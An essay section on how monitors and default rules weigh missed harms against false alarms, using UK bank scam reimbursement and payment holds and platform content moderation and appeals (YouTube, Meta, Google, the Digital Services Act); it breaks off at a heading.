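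## Who pays for the mistake: evidence from fraud screening

An organisation can accurately measure how well its monitor and reviewers perform and still choose a bad default if someone else pays for its mistakes. Bank payments are a good test of this because missed scams and wrongly delayed payments both cost money, and Britain recently changed who bears those costs.

Disputes begin when a bank's monitor flags a payment and the customer insists it is genuine. Often the customer is right. But in an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster has tricked the customer into making the payment, so the bank may find nothing wrong when it checks the customer's identity and consent. UK customers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

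### The customer's instruction

In 2018, criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband Robin to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple believed they were moving the money to "safe accounts", and went to a Barclays branch to arrange each of the two payments. On the first visit, Robin falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Barclays phoned Fiona before making each transfer, and both times she confirmed that she had requested it and wanted to go ahead.

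She later sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). It held that a bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's own instruction. If the account has enough money, the bank must pay promptly, whether or not the payment is wise. Refusing would breach that duty unless the bank's terms with the customer allowed it to refuse.

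Philipp had relied on earlier cases in which courts expected banks to refuse suspicious instructions. The court explained that in those cases an agent had given instructions on the customer's behalf, whereas Philipp had given hers herself. An agent has no authority to defraud the customer, so a bank with good reason to suspect that an agent is doing so cannot assume that the customer has authorised the payment.

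Under this default, a disputed payment goes ahead and the customer bears the loss. This is defensible because people are entitled to take risks with their own money, and banks would have a lot of power over their customers if they could block any payment they thought foolish. The court said that whether banks should reimburse victims was a question for regulators, government and Parliament, and did not argue that victims ought to bear these losses.

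The default is weak against scams because deceived customers usually confirm the payment too, so a confirmation is almost no evidence that the payment is genuine. Suppose that when the bank phones, 95% of scam victims say yes, as do all other customers. A yes then raises the odds that the payment is genuine by only about 5%. In the coding example, by contrast, the person's approval more than tripled the odds that a flagged command was harmless.

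### Four days to investigate

Before 30 October 2024, a UK bank that suspected a scam had to make or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day. Since then, it has been able to hold the payment for up to 72 hours longer. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* argued that banks needed this time to investigate and break the fraudster's "spell".

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, explains the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank must have reasonable grounds, based on objective facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because even people with very regular habits sometimes make one.

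A bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who could help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs. If it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must pay immediately. If it is still suspicious on the fourth day, it must pay or refuse, and the delay gives it no new grounds for refusing.

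There is a strong argument for holding these payments first instead of checking them after they are sent. Frontier Economics reports that in the first year of the new reimbursement rules, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of scam claims from the firms that received the money. The rest was usually gone, although someone other than the victim might have to bear the loss.

Delaying a payment can also harm customers. The Society of Licensed Conveyancers, which represents property lawyers, told the BBC that a four-day freeze could be catastrophic for people buying a home (BBC's *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments*). UK Finance, the banks' trade association, replied that banks would use the power only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which the law already requires.

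If a held payment turns out to be genuine, the bank owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay caused, including late-payment fees charged by other companies. But the FCA says the bank does not owe wider losses, such as the profit from an investment that the customer could not make in time. A buyer whose house purchase collapsed would presumably bear most of the loss.

### Banks must reimburse victims

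On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the delay power began, the law also changed who pays for missed scams. UK payment firms must now reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100.

A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. This exception does not apply if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to protect themselves. Firms reject only about 3% of claims by value because of the customer's carelessness, though one firm did so in more than a quarter of its cases. A customer who wrongly overrules the monitor may therefore still get most of the money back.

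The scheme does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts. The delay power is also limited to payments within the UK, so neither reform would have helped Fiona Philipp, whose payments went abroad.

An invented example shows how much these rules could affect the choice of default. Suppose a monitor flags a £10,000 payment that the customer insists is genuine. If it is a scam, releasing it loses the full £10,000. If it is genuine, holding it costs £500, made up of £20 in late charges, which the bank must refund, and £480 from a missed deal, which it need not. Assume that a hold always stops a scam, and that the customer qualifies for reimbursement less the £100 deduction. The cost rule then gives a different answer for each party:

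| Whose losses count | If a scam goes through | If a genuine payment is held | Hold if the odds that it is genuine are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | £10,000 | £500 | 20 to 1 |
| The sending bank's, without reimbursement | £0 | £20 | Never hold |
| The sending bank's, with reimbursement | £4,950 | £20 | About 250 to 1 |
| The customer's, without reimbursement | £10,000 | £480 | About 21 to 1 |
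| The customer's, with reimbursement | £100 | £480 | About 0.2 to 1 |

Whoever bears the loss from missed scams will favour the monitor, while those who bear the loss from false alarms will favour letting payments go ahead. A bank that doesn't have to reimburse victims has no financial reason to hold a flagged payment, but requiring reimbursement gives it a reason to hold far too many. If the monitor flags 101 of these payments and one is a scam, holding them all saves the bank £2,950 but leaves everyone combined £40,000 worse off.

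The bank's real threshold is probably lower, because holding a payment takes staff time and annoys customers. If that added £80 to the cost of each false alarm, the bank would hold payments only at odds below about 50 to 1, which is still too high. The table also omits some of the customer's losses. In a survey of the public cited by Frontier Economics, only 15% of scam victims said the experience had not affected them in the long term, and reimbursement does not undo the long-term effects.

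The same conflict can arise inside a company that uses coding agents. If the security team is held responsible for deleted databases and the developers for missed deadlines, they will want different defaults for the same command, even if they agree on how likely it is to do harm. Neither team should choose the default alone.

### Two disputes in New Zealand

Two New Zealand cases show both kinds of error. In *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026), the country's Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes a customer, Antonio, who phoned his bank on a Friday afternoon in January 2025 to pay NZ$500,000 for gold. The bank asked for signed written instructions, and he sent them immediately. It still refused to pay, because the sum was large, gold was a high-risk investment and he had been scammed a week earlier.

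Antonio called several times over the weekend, but the bank did not clearly explain its concerns until Monday. He promptly sent the evidence it wanted. On Tuesday, having heard nothing more, he arranged the payment another way. By then exchange rates had moved, and the gold cost him an extra $5,000.

The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to hold the payment and did not owe him the $5,000. He accepted $1,000 for poor service and $500 for lost interest. The decision to hold seems right, since a scam could have cost 100 times as much as the delay did. Holding was worthwhile if the chance of a scam was above about 1%, and the previous week's scam alone could justify a higher estimate. But that risk justified only as much delay as the bank needed to investigate. The bank could have asked for the evidence on Friday, but it had little financial reason to hurry.

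The other customer, Lucas, made three transfers totalling $95,000 to a bank in Luxembourg in July and August 2025, for what he believed was a cryptocurrency investment. The first transfer triggered his bank's fraud detection system, and the bank phoned him. In *Bank breached own policy by failing to ask about purpose of payment* (2026), the ombudsman found that the bank had confirmed Lucas was making the payment but had not asked what it was for.

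The monitor had correctly flagged the payment, but the call could not show whether it was part of a scam, because in this kind of scam the real account holder makes the payment. The ombudsman concluded that Lucas would probably have answered honestly if asked what the payment was for, and that the bank should then have warned him about investment scams. Some fraudsters coach their victims to give false answers, so asking would not always work. The bank offered Lucas $47,500, half his loss, and he accepted.

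Lucas's bank had breached its own policy, whereas the British scheme requires reimbursement even if the bank did everything properly. This difference affects which default a bank will prefer. If a bank pays only when it has been careless, it can protect itself by asking good questions, giving a warning and then letting the customer decide. A bank that must pay even when it was careful has more reason to hold or refuse the payment, because a warning that doesn't change the customer's mind saves it nothing unless it can prove the customer was grossly negligent.

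### What British firms changed

Frontier Economics evaluated the British scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator, which had introduced it. Its July 2026 report gives some evidence that firms changed their defaults when they became liable for fraud they missed.

Before reimbursement became mandatory, many large banks had joined a voluntary code to reimburse scam victims. In 2023, members returned 68% of scam losses, while firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The mandate therefore increased the incentive to stop customers' scam payments more for firms outside the code. Six of the 12 outside firms that described their actions had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms that already reimbursed victims.

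This is weak evidence on its own. Frontier Economics classified the firms' written answers itself and calls the results illustrative. With so few firms, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight. Firms outside the code may also have had weaker controls and been catching up.

One firm expected the new rules to raise its annual losses from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million. Its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm began holding flagged payments while it investigated them. A representative said that reducing its financial risk, "to be brutally honest, was the main driver behind the investment". The firm's losses were about half what it had forecast.

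### Whether scams fell

Frontier Economics requested data from 23 payment firms to measure the effect on scams. It estimated scam numbers and losses from 19 of them, which together handle 95% of transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. It compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, leaving out the months in between because firms were already preparing for the change. It dated each scam by its payment date. To compare losses, it counted only scams that customers reported within six months, so that recent scams had as much time to come to light as earlier ones.

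| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |

Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after adjusting for the time of year. Firms' total reimbursement bill did not change, because they reimbursed a larger share of smaller losses. But they spent an estimated extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Subtracting that from the fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

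In its response, UK Finance (2026) disputes this picture. It points out that victims of romance and investment scams may take months or years to discover the fraud, so figures based on the payment date undercount these cases. Its own figures, based on the date when a firm closed the claim, show losses rising by 19% in 2025.

Both sets of figures could be right. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the claims firms closed in 2025 would be for payments made before the reform. When it regrouped its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the results broadly matched UK Finance's. The six-month limit also applies equally to both periods, so undercounting alone does not create a false decline. Undercounting would exaggerate the decline if fraudsters moved towards scams that take longer to discover, and the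 evaluation could not yet measure those scams.

Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that authorised push payment scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and that the number of cases rose by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for something that never arrives. Victims usually notice this fairly soon, so slow reporting is unlikely to explain most of the increase in cases. The figures include business and international payments that the scheme does not cover, but they suggest that any early improvement did not last across the whole market.

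It is also hard to tell how much of the first year's fall was due to reimbursement. The rules applied to every firm from the same date, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. The delay power took effect three weeks later and could have contributed, as could the expansion of Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the recipient's name matches the account.

Frontier Economics' best evidence is that firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some not at all. Some of this could have happened anyway, because firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms started with rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, a difference too large to attribute to bad luck. Reimbursement probably caused some of the fall, though nobody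 can say how much.

Some scams may have moved to payments for which banks are not liable. The scheme does not cover international payments or transfers within the same bank. Customers' losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in scams using same-bank transfers. Some firms told Frontier Economics that focusing on scams the scheme covers had taken resources away from other fraud, as one would expect if liability guides their spending.

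If the scheme caused the whole increase in international losses, and slower scams fell as much as faster ones, the net result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain each year. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because scams would probably have grown without the scheme.

### The cost of false alarms

None of these totals includes the cost of delaying genuine payments. Firms told Frontier Economics they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But the firms did not provide comparable figures on how often they hold payments, how many of their flags are false alarms or how many genuine payments they delay. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether banks are using the delay power well.

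The missing costs could be large enough to matter. If each wrongly held payment cost the customer £500, as in the example, 34,000 to 58,000 a year would cancel the net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If each cost £20, it would take 850,000 to 1.45 million. Most delays probably cost closer to £20 than £500, but a few could be extremely expensive. One firm worried about businesses that could not pay their staff, and a consumer organisation described how hard an account freeze was for a woman who could barely leave home and relied on online banking.

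Firms say they try to concentrate these checks where the risk is highest. One firm focuses on customers it considers likely victims, including older people with large balances who are not confident with technology. This spares most customers, but a fairly small group bears most of the false alarms. Another firm said it held more genuine payments when the rules began, then fewer as its controls improved. Some customers who complained about an interruption were later grateful for it.

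The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about UK banks, reported relatively few about delays. That is only mildly reassuring, because many people whose payments arrived late would not bother to complain, even if the delay had harmed them. A scam victim can recover thousands of pounds by making a claim, but somebody whose payment was late may be entitled only to a small charge, or to nothing.

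Better figures should be possible. In its consultation on the delay power, the FCA proposed comparing the number of delayed payments that banks later completed with the number they found to be fraudulent. Its final guidance tells banks to record how long each delay lasted and whether they made the payment in the end. Publishing those numbers for each bank would show roughly how many genuine payments it delays for every scam it stops.

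### Paying the same share of both losses

UK Finance wants technology and telecommunications companies to help pay for fraud prevention. According to Business Quarter, 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications networks. UK Finance represents the firms that currently pay, so it has an interest in sharing the cost. But the proposal makes sense, because those companies can remove some scams before a bank has to judge a payment. The proposal would not stop a bank from holding too many of the remaining payments.

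The law could make a bank weigh the two errors properly by requiring it to pay the same share of both losses. In the £10,000 example, the sending bank already pays about half the loss from a scam. If it also paid half the £500 that a wrongly held payment costs, it would hold the payment only when the odds against a scam were below about 20 to 1, which is also the best threshold for all parties combined.

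The exact loss would be hard to work out, because customers could exaggerate their lost profit and banks would struggle to check it. A fixed sum for each day of a wrongful hold, perhaps rising with the size of the payment, would be simpler. It would undercompensate somebody who lost a house, but it would give banks a reason to settle disputes quickly, so Antonio's bank might have asked for his evidence on Friday.

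## Which mistakes can be undone: evidence from content moderation

A social media platform that wrongly removes a post can put it back, just as a bank that wrongly delays a payment can refund the late fees. But the platform usually corrects the mistake only if the user appeals, and by then the post may no longer matter. A default of removing posts first and reviewing them later can therefore cause harm that restoring the posts doesn't undo.

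Platforms also depend on their defaults more than banks do. People produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, and reviewers can look at only a tiny fraction. For the rest, the outcome depends on a monitor's score and the thresholds the company chose.

### Two thresholds

The monitor is usually a classifier that estimates how likely a post is to break the platform's rules. If the estimate is above a high threshold, software removes the post. If it is between that threshold and a lower one, a person reviews the post. If it is below the lower threshold, nothing happens unless a user reports the post. Anyone whose post the platform removes can appeal.

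The cost rule shows why there are two thresholds. Here *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rules, and *r* is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful removal. If a review costs a fraction *c* of a wrongful removal and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest choice is to

- remove the post automatically if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- leave it up if *p* is below *c*/*r*
- have a person review it if *p* is in between.

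If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal and a review is a tenth as bad as one, software should remove posts that are more than 90% likely to break the rules and ignore those below 2.5%. If reviewers become so scarce that a review is half as bad as a wrongful removal, the thresholds move to 50% and 12.5%. If a review is more than 0.8 times as bad as a wrongful removal, no post is worth reviewing, and software should remove everything above 20%.

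### YouTube removes more videos

YouTube faced this problem in early 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit automated enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. It chose instead to let software remove many more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless.

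The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first quarter after it. The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. All three cite YouTube's own data.

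| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals doubled between the two quarters, but reinstatements almost quadrupled. If uploaders whose videos YouTube wrongly removed were equally likely to appeal in both quarters, wrongful removals almost quadrupled too. Yet the share of removals that uploaders appealed stayed just under 3% even as the monitor's decisions became less reliable. Many uploaders may not have noticed the removal or may not have thought an appeal was worth the effort.

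YouTube accepted the largest loss of accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. This was sensible, since a missed video in these categories can do far more harm than a wrongful removal. Early removal also prevented some harm. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten, although some would never have found an audience anyway.

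During this period, YouTube also did not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Normally a removal can lead to a strike, and YouTube terminates a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Channel removals stayed at roughly two million a quarter even though video removals doubled. A wrongly removed video is fairly easy to restore, but a creator who loses a channel may also lose an audience and an income. By September, YouTube was planning to bring back more human review.

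### Meta removes fewer posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead relaxed its rules in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "censoring too much trivial content", in a post quoted in *Racist comments targeting politicians tripled since Meta relaxed its rules* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that the change was a trade-off, according to Truth on the Market (2025).

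According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept looking for illegal and severely harmful posts but relied more on users to report lesser violations before it acted. This gives more influence to anyone who organises false reports. Meta also raised the thresholds for automatic removal, sometimes required several layers of review, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. It began using language models to take posts out of the review queue when they were very probably harmless.

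Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items for hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million. Hateful-content removals fell partly because Meta changed its rules, which now allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to remove.

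Meta says that its mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025 and by more than 75% by the second (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). Engadget notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. Later that year, Meta began publishing its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts wrongful removals that quarter at over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, a combined total of more than half a million a day. The latest figures, for the first half of 2026, put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)).

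Mistaken removals can fall sharply with only a small improvement in accuracy if a platform also removes far fewer posts. In December 2024, Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals might be wrong. Suppose that share fell from 15% to 10%. If Meta still removed 1,000 posts, wrongful removals would fall only from 150 to 100. For wrongful removals to fall by 75%, to about 38, Meta would have to remove only 375 posts in total, and correct removals would fall from 850 to about 338.

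In this example, Meta avoids about 112 wrongful removals by giving up about 512 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is at least 4.6 times as bad as leaving up one that breaks the rules. This could easily be true for the trivial content Kaplan mentioned, but it is hard to believe for threats of violence. The real figures may be better or worse, because the 75% fall is for the United States and the precision figures are worldwide.

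### Whether harmful posts became more common

Precision cannot show how many harmful posts a monitor misses, since Meta estimates it by checking a sample of posts it has already removed (Meta's *Precision* (2025)). For misses, the company publishes prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. It says prevalence has mostly been stable since the change. The main exception is violent and graphic content, shown here for Facebook:

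| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how samples were labelled |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
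| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

Prevalence roughly tripled over the period. Some of that increase was real, since Meta itself attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to say how much. The measurement may have changed again, because the company announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)).

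SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, makes the more basic criticism that prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so a post that Meta decides to allow drops out of the figure even if just as many people see it. Prevalence can therefore stay stable under looser rules even if users see more of what the old rules prohibited.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and a new presidency began during the second period, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. But the study used the same standard for abuse in both periods, unlike Meta's own figures.

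There is still a good argument for what Meta did. EFF (2025), an American civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had censored LGBTQ+ content. Some improvements also require no trade-off. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while Meta's overall precision stayed at about 90%. Meta credits the fall to language models that caught what its other systems had missed.

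### A father's photographs

Some penalties are much harder to reverse than the removal of a post. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times wrote about Mark, a father in San Francisco, in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). In February 2021 his son's genitals were swollen and painful, and a nurse asked for photos before an emergency video appointment. Mark took them on his Android phone, and Google's automated system flagged them as child sexual abuse.

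Google closed his account. He lost his emails, contacts, photos and phone plan, as The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* recounts. In December, the San Francisco police informed him by letter that they had investigated him, and enclosed copies of search warrants. Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) quotes Hill as writing that the investigator had asked Google for the father's searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored.

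The police concluded that there had been "no crime committed". According to EFF, Mark sent Google documents showing this, but the company refused to hear his appeal or restore the account, even after The New York Times contacted it. Police in Houston cleared another father in a similar case.

Google employees, not just a machine, had looked at the flagged photo and the rest of Mark's collection. But a photo taken for a doctor can look the same as one taken for a much worse reason, so another reviewer looking at the same image might have made the same mistake. The police, however, had information about why Mark took the photo.

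Outside evidence should reopen a decision if the original reviewers did not have it and if the evidence would probably have been different had the accusation been true. The police finding meets both conditions. Mark's own claim of innocence would not have met the second, since a guilty person would say the same. A record of the medical appointment would be fairly good evidence, because Google could ask the doctor to confirm it.

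Google can reopen a decision and still be right to uphold it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google is right about nine in ten of the people whose accounts it closes for this reason, and that the police are 50 times as likely to clear an innocent parent as a guilty one. When the police clear a parent, the odds of guilt fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 5.6. Google should still keep the account closed if wrongly restoring it is more than 5.6 times as bad as wrongly keeping it closed, which is a reasonable view when the suspected crime is child abuse. A typical appeal would also include far less evidence than the police had searched.

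Withholding everything in the account is much harder to defend. Google could have returned his contacts, emails and other photos while still refusing to have him as a customer. That would have undone much of the harm to an innocent father at little risk to anyone else. Because it could not have undone the police investigation, there is good reason to be more careful before reporting somebody than before removing a file.

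### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions in several ways. A platform that restricts a post or account must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the restriction. The user can then complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint solely by automated means (European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026)). Users can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, usually free of charge, or go to court. People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the out-of-court bodies too, so the law covers misses as well as false alarms.

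Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms must engage with dispute settlement bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. Most of the cases concern the platforms' own rules. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that its job is to check whether each decision was consistent with the platform's policies.

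Users who appeal moderation decisions often win. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. The first two rows below are more recent and come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up figures from platforms' official reports. The other rows come from Appeals Centre Europe.

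| Type of decision | Period | Number decided | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the platform | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Disputes at all out-of-court bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, no content from the platform | April 2025–March 2026 | 7,378 | 100% |

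The last row is due to a default rule. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide for the user without seeing it. These default decisions made up 72% of the Centre's total, and similar ones probably account for much of the 85.5% figure. They show that platforms often failed to defend their moderation decisions, but not that those decisions were wrong.

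Where the Appeals Centre saw the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove posts and 63% of decisions to leave them up. For account suspensions the rate was only 35%, but the Centre had received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. Account suspensions get much less independent review than post removals, even though losing an account is usually worse than losing a post.

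Users who win may also see no change. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for another out-of-court body, User Rights, report that TikTok's handling of content matched that body's recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. The default in favour of users would be much stronger if platforms had to restore an account whenever they failed to send the evidence against it. That could be dangerous when the accusation is among the most serious, but a platform that has the evidence could avoid having to restore the account by sending it.

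The requirement for human involvement also has limits. Platforms decided about 250,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025, so even if a person takes part in each decision, they may have only seconds to consider it. The first stage of Mark's case would have satisfied such a rule because Google employees had looked at his photos, but he needed somebody to consider the new evidence.

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

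The overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform is wrong. People choose which decisions to challenge, and those who think they have a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so these figures do not show that platforms get half of their decisions wrong.

Two invented platforms show how misleading it can be. Each removes a million posts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
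|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 (5%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Share of these that users appeal | 20% | 5% |
| Share of correct removals that users appeal | 1% | 1.2% |
| Total appeals | 19,500 | 19,600 |
| Appeals that succeed | 10,000 (51%) | 10,000 (51%) |

If the platforms decide every appeal correctly, both have the same overturn rate and almost the same number of appeals. But Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, and its users are less likely to appeal them.

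Meta estimates that about 9% of Facebook's removals are wrong, while the Appeals Centre overturns 55% of those it reviews. The figures differ because the Appeals Centre reviews only removals that users dispute, and this selection alone could produce a difference of this size. They may also differ because Meta's own staff and contractors label its samples, and because Meta's figure is worldwide and the Appeals Centre's is European.

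Overturn rates can change even when accuracy does not. Maynard found that YouTube suspended 1.5 million users in the second half of 2025 for filing "manifestly unfounded complaints". If the suspensions discourage weak appeals, the overturn rate will rise. If they also deter people with good cases, the rate could fall while more mistakes go uncorrected.

A random sample of all decisions would be a much better measure. Meta already uses one for removals, with a third person deciding when two reviewers disagree about a label. Outside auditors could label the same sample, along with a sample of posts that the monitor left up. Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. The Appeals Centre found that the post broke the platform's hate speech rules in 84% of the disputes it could review from digiQ, a Slovak group. That is not the error rate for Slovak posts, but it is a good reason to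 test the monitor in Slovak.

### When an appeal comes too late

"Remove first, review later" can mean either that the platform reviews every automatic removal itself or that it waits for users to appeal. Let *a* be the chance that somebody corrects a wrongful removal, and *s* the share of the post's value that remains when it returns. The expected loss from a wrongful removal, as a share of the post's value, is then 1 − *as* instead of 1.

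Suppose a wrongful removal that is never corrected does 1 unit of harm. If a platform waits for appeals, one in ten wrongful removals ends in a successful appeal, and restored posts keep 80% of their value, the average harm falls only to 0.92. If the platform instead reviews its automatic removals within the hour, corrects 90% of the mistakes and preserves 95% of the posts' value, the average falls to about 0.15. If leaving up a post that breaks the rules also does 1 unit of harm, software should remove a post when the probability that it breaks the rules exceeds about 48% in the first case and 13% in the second, ignoring the cost of the reviews. A right to appeal therefore does little to justify a low threshold when few people use it.

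Removing a post before a person reviews it is most defensible when the post could do serious harm within hours and little would be lost by restoring it later. A video that seems to encourage an attack is a good candidate. An old lecture that the monitor has mistaken for extremist propaganda is another, as long as a person checks it soon and the channel receives no strike in the meantime.

An appeal can still be useful months later if the post keeps its value. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. But the Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to issue a decision, and restoring a post about an election, a protest or a missing person that late would do almost no good.

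Leaving posts up until somebody complains can also cause harm that can't be undone. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit sent the Appeals Centre hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and found against Meta in all of them, but several of the comments were still up. Even if they were removed later, the players and other users could already have read them.

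When a post is both urgent and uncertain, the platform can add a warning screen or show it to fewer people until a reviewer decides. Either measure is easier to reverse than removal, but a post that matters only today can still lose its value before the review, so reviewers should handle these cases first.

Suspended accounts need to stay recoverable for longer. The police letter reached Mark about ten months after he took the photographs. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes only about accounts suspended in the previous six months, and none about child sexual abuse material. A platform that suspends an account over a serious accusation should keep the account's contents for at least as long as an investigation is likely to last, so that a person who proves their innocence can get them back.

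## How each default can be exploited

In most of the errors described so far, such as Omnilert flagging a crisp packet as a gun and Google flagging medical photos as abuse, nobody was trying to mislead the system. A well-known default gives people a reason to try, because anyone with something to gain knows which signal to corrupt.

In October 2026, a year-old company called Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. The company sells a tool that files copyright claims automatically and, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026), runs 500 YouTube channels of AI-generated videos. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube's automated system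 accepted the claim, removed the video, gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov ignored her, but it dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. It said it did so because the video had earned no money and attracted no viewers, although the video had been watched 125,000 times.

Media Nov may not have meant to claim a song it didn't own, since a tool filed the claim. But it had little reason to check, because the claim succeeded without evidence and Media Nov seems to have faced no penalty for being wrong.

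### When an objection is enough

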